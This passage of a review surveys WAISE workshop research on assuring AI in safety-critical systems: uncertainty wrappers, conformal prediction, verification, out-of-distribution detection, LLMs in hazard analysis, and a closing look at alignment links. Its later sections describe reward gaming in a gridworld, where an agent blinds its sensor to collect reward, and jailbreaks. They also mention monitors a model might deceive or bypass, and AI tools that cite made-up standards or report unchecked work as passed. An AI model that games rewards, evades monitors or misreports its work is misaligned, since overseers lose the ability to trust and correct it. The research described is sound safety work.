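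This is probably the most practical idea in the wrapper research, since an assessor can see how much each weakness matters. Some inputs, including the time spent out of scope, are still expert guesses. The formula also needs independent test cases, which driving data rarely provide.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues had a network classify the same traffic sign in ten successive images and took a majority vote. The network was wrong on 7.9% of single images. If those errors were independent, the vote over all ten would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time, but it was wrong 3.7% of the time because rain or dirt on the lens spoils one image after another. An uncertainty wrapper that took the whole series into account could guarantee, at 99.9% confidence, an error rate below 0.72%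 for 65.9% of cases.

That guarantee looks too strong. The calibration data came from only 392 series, each showing one physical sign. The researchers reused each series in 28 simulated weather and road settings. If each sign counted once, even a perfect record on all 392 would support a bound no lower than about 1.7%. The settings add some information, so the right figure probably lies between 1.7% and the guaranteed one. Groß and colleagues found no overconfidence on their test data, but they built those data in the same way.

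The wrapper has had some use outside the laboratory's own driving examples. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues applied it to flow cytometry, a technique for analysing cells, in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023). Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project with the automotive engineering company IAV that added a wrapper to an existing AI component.

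### Conformal prediction

A wrapper leaves the model's answer unchanged and estimates the chance that it is wrong. In conformal prediction, the engineer instead chooses the error rate, and the method widens the answer into a set or region that contains the truth with the corresponding probability. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), this works with any trained model and requires no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution.

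At WAISE in 2022, de Grancey, Adam and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the boxes that a detector draws around pedestrians (*Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees*). They counted a box as correct if it contained the whole true box. Cheng, Schuster and Burton used the same criterion in work presented at the same workshop, but they enlarged boxes by the largest amounts needed in the training data. Conformal prediction uses data not used in training and attaches a probability to the enlargement.

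Suppose an engineer has 999 calibration images with one pedestrian each and accepts an error rate of 10%. For each image, the engineer records a score, for example the largest number of pixels by which the true box extends beyond the predicted one on any side. The engineer then sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest, since (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900. If that score is 12 pixels, the software adds 12 pixels to every side of each new predicted box.

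The proof assumes that the new image comes from the same source as the other 999. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 900th smallest calibration score is at least 90%. For an error rate of 0.1%, the rule picks the 999th smallest score, which is the largest, so the method can't support a lower error rate with 999 images.

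The guarantee holds only on average over cases, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. If 900 of 1,000 pedestrians appear by day and 100 at night, the boxes could cover 95% of the daytime pedestrians and only 45% of the nighttime ones, and overall coverage would still be 90%.

De Grancey and colleagues note that the 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. For one set of 999 images, the true coverage will usually lie between 88% and 92%, and with 99 images the spread is about three times as wide. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for the single predictor an engineer has, which is closer to what a safety case needs.

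New data must also resemble the calibration data, because coverage may fail under distribution shift, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) points out. Missed objects are also a problem. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box to enlarge. Mukama (2024), in *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions*, lists this as a limitation of a later conformal method, whose guarantees apply only to detected objects.

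Despite these limits, the method is useful because it takes little computation and requires no retraining. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applied it to railway signals, using a new set of images taken from a train driver's point of view. But a 90% guarantee on the position of a bounding box covers only a small part of the claim that a car will not hit anyone.

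Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues compared the two methods at WAISE in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (2023). The wrapper was the most reliable at estimating the chance that a single answer is wrong, though they acknowledge that conformal prediction was not designed for that task. A combination of the two was best at producing sets of possible answers. Its sets adapted better to the difficulty of the case, and their coverage held up better within particular kinds of situation, which is the weakness in the day-and-night example. All four researchers work at the institute that developed the wrapper, so an independent comparison would be welcome, but the result is plausible because an engineer who can separate rainy scenes from dry ones has information that plain conformal prediction ignores.

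### Proofs about networks

All these numbers come from samples, whereas neural network verification proves mathematically that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a given region. Exact proofs take a lot of computation, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes applying them to large networks as a continuing problem. One way to reduce the computation is to prove the property on a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original.

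Fateh Boudardara and three colleagues presented a method of this kind at WAISE in 2022, according to dblp's *41st SAFECOMP Workshops 2022*. Their method merges neurons and uses intervals instead of single numbers as the merged neuron's weights. A tiny network illustrates the idea with a merging rule from *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (2020).

Let the input x lie between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron computes x and the other computes 0.8x. The output is twice the first plus the second, or 2.8x, so it never exceeds 2.8. Merging the two neurons replaces their incoming weights with the interval from 0.8 to 1. Their outgoing weights, 2 and 1, give the interval from 1 to 2, which is doubled to 2 to 4 because the merged neuron represents the average of two neurons. The largest possible output of the merged network is 1 × 4 = 4.

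Every output of the original network is also a possible output of the merged one. If the safety limit is 5, the merged network stays below it, which proves that the original does too. If the limit is 3, the merged network can exceed it, so the proof fails even though the original never goes above 2.8. A failed proof therefore doesn't show whether the original network is safe.

Merging neurons can greatly widen the range of possible outputs. With outgoing weights of 2 and −2, the original output lies between 0 and 0.4, while the merged network allows anything from −4 to 4. Merging neurons that do nearly the same thing works better, so *DeepAbstract* (2020) groups neurons by how similarly they behave on sample inputs.

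Where it applies, verification gives the strongest evidence in this section, but it covers little of what a car has to do. Someone must first write down the region and the limits, which is feasible for a controller with a few numerical inputs. For a camera, nobody can write a formula for "every image that contains a pedestrian", so researchers mostly prove robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular image do not change the answer. Such a proof does not show that the original answer was right, and it does not cover the next image.

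### Neuron coverage

Software testers have long measured how much of a program's code their tests run. Neuron coverage applies the same idea to the units of a neural network. Stephanie Abrecht and six colleagues examined this measure in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage and Its Application to Test Generation*, which dblp lists among the 2020 WAISE papers.

The analogy is weak because a line of code often has a purpose that a tester can name, so a line that no test has run is a clear gap. A unit in a network seldom has such a purpose, and its errors depend on how strongly it responds in combination with thousands of others. In the two-neuron network above, any positive input activates both units, so a single test reaches 100% coverage and shows almost nothing. In a large network, a test set with no wheelchairs could still activate every unit. Low coverage may be a reason to look for more varied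 images, but high coverage does not give an engineer a failure rate for a safety case.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection, which should cover some of what calibration misses, has become a regular topic at WAISE. dblp's *42nd SAFECOMP Workshops 2023* lists a paper on it by Romain Xu-Darme and four colleagues, who identify patterns in the input. dblp's *43rd SAFECOMP Workshops 2024* lists two more, including *Language Models as Reasoners for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, in which Konstantin Kirchheim and Frank Ortmeier used large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can answer questions and write.

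Language models are attractive because they can draw on general knowledge. A statistical detector compares a new image with the training images and may raise an alarm over harmless differences in colour or texture. A language model given a description of the scene could flag a sofa on a motorway as out of place, even if nobody had collected images of sofas on motorways. It could also make different kinds of errors, so it would need testing like any other component.

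That testing is a problem for the whole approach. Kläs and colleagues argue that nobody can justify an absolute detection rate for advanced detectors without a representative sample of everything outside the scope, which nobody has. Researchers can measure how often a detector raises false alarms on normal data, and rank detectors on chosen sets of strange images. But a detector that finds 95% of the strange images in one collection may find far fewer on the road. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence, but not relying on them in a numerical argument. This advice seems right, and it still applies to a more knowledgeable detector.

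### Whether classifiers belong in critical systems

Given the figures above, Tommaso Zoppi and three colleagues asked a fair question in the title of their 2024 WAISE position paper, *Bringing Classifiers into Critical Systems: Are We Barking up the Wrong Tree?*

At the stop-sign target of 0.2%, a car that meets one stop sign an hour would miss one about every 500 hours. The most critical electronics are expected to fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours. To match that, the rest of the car would have to keep all but one in 200,000 misses from causing harm. The comparison is rough, since most missed stop signs do not end in a crash and the standard for electronics was not written for perception, but a gap of five orders of magnitude is too large for better calibration to close.

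A classifier working alone would therefore be unsuitable for the most dangerous functions. There is a stronger case for a classifier that can abstain, within a system that has a planned response when it does. Kläs and colleagues mention several responses, including slowing down, handing over to the driver and switching to a simpler algorithm already shown to be safe. In that design, a wrapper mainly serves to trigger the response at the right moment. However, too many false alarms would make the car unusable, and a fallback that relies on the same camera as the classifier may also fail in fog.

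### Pixel defects and generated text

*Risk Analysis of One-Pixel Image Defects in Safety-Critical Deep Neural Networks*, in the 2025 workshop volume edited by Törngren and colleagues, addresses a much narrower problem. Three years earlier, another SAFECOMP workshop had published a paper on testing and verifying networks against sparse pixel defects.

A broken pixel suits safety engineering unusually well because engineers can list every case. A camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 2.1 million positions. If a defective pixel is always black or white, each image has about 4.1 million variants, which a computer could test one by one. If the pixel can take any value, verification can treat its whole range as an interval. Engineers can then combine the chance that a pixel breaks, the chance that the break changes the output, and the harm that would follow, much as they would for other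 hardware faults. The result still depends on which images they start from.

SafeComp's *Conference Scientific Program* (2026) lists a position paper by Kläs, Rasmus Adler, Thorsten Honroth and Tuhinangshu Gangopadhyay on the practical challenges of quantifying uncertainty for general-purpose AI in generative tasks. Wrappers and conformal prediction both need a clear definition of an error, such as misclassifying a stop sign or drawing a box that misses the pedestrian. Errors in generated text are harder to define. A summary can be accurate in nine sentences and misleading in the tenth, or leave out an important fact, and two experts may disagree about whether it is acceptable. A general-purpose model also has no fixed scope for a wrapper to check, and it is hard to decide which requests are similar enough to share a leaf of the wrapper's decision tree.

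Kläs and Honroth also wrote a second position paper in the programme, with two co-authors, about assuring an LLM that extracts structured information from clinical reports. Because the task is so narrow, a person can compare each extracted item with the report and count the errors.

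## Language models, and the link with AI safety research, 2021 to 2026

Language models matter to safety engineers because some need a safety case of their own, like the one that reads clinical reports, and others might help engineers write one. The WAISE calls for papers from 2018, 2019, 2022 and 2024 all list AI applied to safety engineering as a topic, but only the 2024 call mentions generative AI and LLMs.

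### How the calls for papers changed

| Topic in the call | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment, goal alignment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scalable oversight | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Negative side effects | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safe exploration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution shift | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generative AI in safety engineering | No | No | No | Yes |

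WAISE's organisers made their largest cut to the call for papers straight after the first edition, dropping alignment, scalable oversight, the weaponisation of AI and the trolley problem from the 2019 call. The topics for 2022 were nearly the same as in 2019, but the organisers had removed the introductory passage about combining philosophy with engineering. Scalable oversight returned in the 2024 call with its original 2018 wording. This may be because of language models, since a person can't easily check everything a model writes, but the organisers gave no reason in the call.

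Each of the later calls for papers kept four of the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so the organisers cut the broad questions about values but kept most of the technical ones, which engineers can more easily turn into tests. However, a call is weak evidence of what a workshop does. The 2022 call listed 25 topics, and that year's edition had seven papers.

The 2025 papers fit the 2024 call fairly well. Of the nine that Törngren and colleagues published, one used generative AI for fault tree analysis, another used it to look for unsafe interactions between vehicle features, and a third dealt with attacks on language models.

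### Asking ChatGPT about a water heater

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber ran an early test of LLMs as assistants. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that describes a system as controllers sending commands and receiving feedback. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

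The simplest of Diemert and Weber's three test systems was a water heater with a tank, a heating element, a thermometer and a controller. The dangerous event was water leaving the tank at more than 90 °C. The harder versions added parts such as valves and a heat exchanger. Diemert and Weber described each system to ChatGPT in short sentences and asked 78 questions, such as whether switching the heater on too early could cause the dangerous event. They then labelled the words of every answer as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

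Of the 78 answers, 50 (64%) contained something useful and 46 (59%) contained something wrong. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 17% for the next and 36% for the most complex, which is still far simpler than a car.

Diemert and Weber, for example, asked ChatGPT whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the water. It correctly answered no, but wrongly added that the valve does not affect the temperature of the water flowing out. Incoming water cools the tank, so an analyst who believed the explanation could overlook the dangerous case, where the valve stays shut and the heater keeps warming the same water.

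The percentages come from a version of ChatGPT released in January 2023, so they are a poor guide to current models. A more lasting weakness is that the test measured how much of the output was right, while the main worry in hazard analysis is what the analyst leaves out. Diemert and Weber chose the questions themselves and told ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous events. In preliminary trials without that statement, ChatGPT suggested further dangers, such as the water in the tank freezing. The experiment therefore excluded what is arguably the most useful thing an assistant could do.

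The study also had no comparison group of analysts working without ChatGPT. The researchers noticed that reading ChatGPT's explanations, including wrong ones, often led them to further insights, so the word counts may understate its usefulness.

Later studies of newer models also found many errors. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes two of them. In one, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 identified in an STPA. In the other, researchers tried to automate a similar method from the process industry with four leading models, and only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios made sense.

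*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compared models from four vendors on several systems, including automatic emergency braking. The models listed substantially the same losses to prevent, but in different amounts of detail. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because losses such as death, injury and damage to the vehicle are the easiest part of the analysis, and models trained on much the same text may share blind spots. The researchers also applied their tool to itself, and the hazards it listed included citing a made-up safety standard and exporting an unchecked analysis as if it had passed.

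### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event, such as an emergency brake failing to engage, and works down through its possible causes. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur together. For example, a dead camera could disable the brake by itself, while two redundant computers would both have to fail.

A missing cause can make the calculated risk too low, and the error won't be visible in the diagram. Suppose an engineer lists two independent causes under an OR gate, each with a chance of one in a million per hour. The calculated risk is about two in a million per hour. If the engineer has overlooked a third cause with a chance of ten in a million per hour, the true risk is about six times the calculated risk.

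*Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, a 2025 WAISE paper by Shentu and Trapp, uses a generative AI assistant to suggest further causes for a fault tree that a person is building. This seems a sensible use of a fallible tool, because an engineer can reject a bad suggestion in a minute and a good one may add a cause that nobody would otherwise have noticed. Siddique agrees that such a tool can widen the search for causes, but warns that it may stick too closely to the way the person has already divided up the system.

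### The Competence Shadow

Siddique, an independent researcher in Ottawa, is more worried about the opposite order of work, in which the AI drafts the analysis and an engineer reviews it. The "competence shadow" is the set of hazards that the engineer fails to consider because of the draft. Siddique describes four causes:

- The draft defines what counts as a hazard, so other kinds are harder to think of.
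- Checking the draft takes up time that the engineer could have spent looking for gaps.
- Engineers doubt their own findings when the AI has not listed them.
- Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule.

The third cause would matter most in a case like Siddique's example of an elder-care robot. A draft based on general robotics might cover collisions and mechanical failures but omit how a person with dementia would react to the robot's warnings. An engineer who thought of that reaction might still leave it out of the analysis.

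Siddique then estimates the share of hazards found under several ways of working, assuming that an analyst alone finds 85% and the AI alone finds 65%.

| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| AI drafts, analyst reviews | 68% |
| AI helps only with formatting and other paperwork | 84% |
| Three analysts and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Analyst works first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

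In the first row, the reviewer can think of only 80% of the possible hazards, spends 30% of the effort looking for new ones, keeps 70% of those found and has 60% of the usual time. Multiplying these gives about 0.10, so the chance of catching a hazard that the AI missed falls from 85% to about 8.6%. The AI finds 65% of the hazards, and the reviewer adds 8.6% of the remaining 35%, or three percentage points.

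The result depends almost entirely on that factor of 0.10, and Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured any of the four numbers behind it in safety engineering. Multiplying them also assumes that an analyst with 30% of the time finds 30% of the hazards, which is probably too pessimistic because people tend to find the obvious hazards early.

The calculations have other problems. Siddique states that the AI-first method matches an analyst working alone once the AI finds 74% of hazards, but the paper's formula gives 84%. The 88% figure for separate work is for three analysts and an AI, but the paper compares it with one analyst. With one analyst and the AI, the same formula gives about 84%, slightly less than the analyst alone, which cannot be right because adding a second list of hazards does not remove any from the first.

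The comparison between the first and last rows is also unfair. Siddique writes that time pressure affects the analyst-first method too, but leaves it out of that method's formula. With the same 40% cut in time, the analyst-first method would find about 67%, no better than the AI-first method. With no cut for either, the figures would be 90% and 70%. So the ranking depends on which method gets enough time, as well as on who goes first.

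The underlying worry is still reasonable. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance made performance 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Consultants are not safety engineers, but the study is better evidence than the formulas. A fairly simple direct test would give engineers a system whose hazards are already known, assign them at random to work with or without an AI draft, and count the hazards they miss. Siddique calls for controlled studies of this kind. Until someone does them, it seems wise for engineers to write their own list before they open the AI's, since this takes little effort.

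### Reward gaming and jailbreaks

Two other WAISE papers are much closer to alignment research. In 2021, Mariya Tsvarkaleva and Louise Dennis presented *No Free Lunch: Overcoming Reward Gaming in AI Safety Gridworlds*, one of the ten papers dblp lists for that year. Reward gaming is another name for reward hacking. The AI Safety Gridworlds are tiny simulated worlds that DeepMind researchers published in 2017 to test learning agents for safety problems.

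In one of these worlds, an agent is supposed to water tomatoes and earns a reward for each one that looks watered. It can also step onto a square that acts like a bucket over its head, making every tomato look watered. The environment keeps a second score, hidden from the agent, for the tomatoes that really are watered. Researchers can therefore detect gaming when the reward is high and the hidden score is low.

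Bragg and Habli's safety case for reinforcement learning needed this kind of evidence about the reward, but it is hard to get outside a simulation. Engineers working on a real car have no complete hidden score, and if they could write one, they would probably use it as the reward. Simple defences also have drawbacks. An agent that discounts unusually high rewards may avoid the bucket, but it may also pass up a legitimate success.

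*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, from the 2025 edition, addresses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests that its safety training should make it refuse. Retrofitting adds protection to an existing model, which matters because many companies adapt someone else's model and cannot afford to train their own. An assessor would want to know how often attacks succeed before and after retrofitting, whether the protection works against new kinds of attack, and whether the model still answers harmless requests.

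Even a low success rate for attacks on a language model can mislead. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. In practice attempts are not independent, and attackers learn from their failures. The failure rates in the rest of WAISE's work describe situations that arise without anyone intending harm, such as a detector missing a pedestrian because of their clothing. People who attack language models search for weak spots, so a safety case for a language model also has to draw on security.

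### Whether WAISE links the two fields

Some evidence supports the idea that WAISE links safety engineering with alignment research. Its founders recruited Russell and Yampolskiy, its calls for papers have kept several alignment problems, and it has published papers that apply engineering methods to them. Ideas have also spread between the fields without a dedicated paper. For example, Abrecht and colleagues added an alignment concern to the list of safety concerns from WAISE.

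The main evidence against a regular exchange with AI safety research is that WAISE has had too few papers on alignment to sustain one. Judging mostly by titles, about five of the 90 papers from the first eight editions deal directly with alignment problems: three from 2018, the one on reward gaming and the one on jailbreaks. A more generous count could add Nascimento's paper on the mindsets of the two fields and a 2021 review of human-in-the-loop learning by Prajit Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, which would make seven, or one in 13. The organisers also had no partner from AI safety research like CSER, which studies existential risks and co-organised the SafeAI workshop in 2019.

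A few papers could still matter if people elsewhere used them, as happened with the WAISE paper on safety concerns, which was used in the car specification ISO/PAS 8800. For the most capable general-purpose models, the obvious place to look for such use is in safety cases, which AI companies have begun to adopt. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that it requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

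The documented link with AI safety research is through the wider safety-case tradition, which is much older than WAISE. British regulators began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms in the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two veterans of that tradition, wrote a paper on where AI assurance might go wrong for a conference of the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, a paper on the Chinese terms for safety and security, summarises their approach as an application of systems engineering, and that summary does not include WAISE.

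According to Zhao, Bloomfield and Rushby advise engineers to place little trust in an AI component that nobody can explain, and to surround it with monitors, independent safeguards and simpler parts whose safety is easier to argue for. The aim is then "safe use of AI" in a particular system rather than "safe AI" in general.

This is good advice for a pedestrian detector, since a radar and a simple braking rule can catch some of its misses. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single stated use and which people may connect to almost anything. An alignment researcher would add that a monitor helps only if the model can't deceive or bypass it, which a pedestrian detector never does. Engineers who write safety cases for such models will need expertise in both safety engineering and alignment, so the founders of WAISE chose the right problem, though the best-known work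 on it has taken place elsewhere.

### AI across SAFECOMP in 2026

By 2026 WAISE was also no longer the only part of its host conference, SafeComp, that covered AI. The main programme had a session called "Safety of AI-Based Systems", chaired by Simon Burton, who had co-written several of WAISE's papers on safety arguments. Another session, on industrial safety engineering in the "AI-era", included a paper on using generative AI to extract requirements from safety standards. Gianpiero Negri of Amazon Robotics gave a keynote on the safety of physical AI. A paper in the hazard analysis session proposed five measures against obscure failures in systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. The programme also included a paper by Bloomfield and Rushby on probabilistic confidence in assurance arguments.

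The two new AI workshops both overlap with WAISE. ORCAS covers overreliance on AI in safety-critical domains, which is also Siddique's subject. DAIES, on dependable AI in embedded systems, overlaps more. GSTF's *Call for Papers* (2026) lists cars, railways, aircraft, robots, medical devices and industrial control among the workshop's applications, and GSTF's *DAIES 2026 Program Now Available* (2026) includes "AI safety engineering" for cars and industry, as well as the dependability assessment of neural networks. A paper on any of these topics could reasonably have gone to WAISE.

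Other conferences have started similar workshops. The University of Kent's *About AI-SS 2026* (2026) announces one alongside EDCC, the European Dependable Computing Conference, to bridge "the dependability and AI research communities". This is close to WAISE's aim in 2018, and the organisers evidently think the two communities are still too separate.
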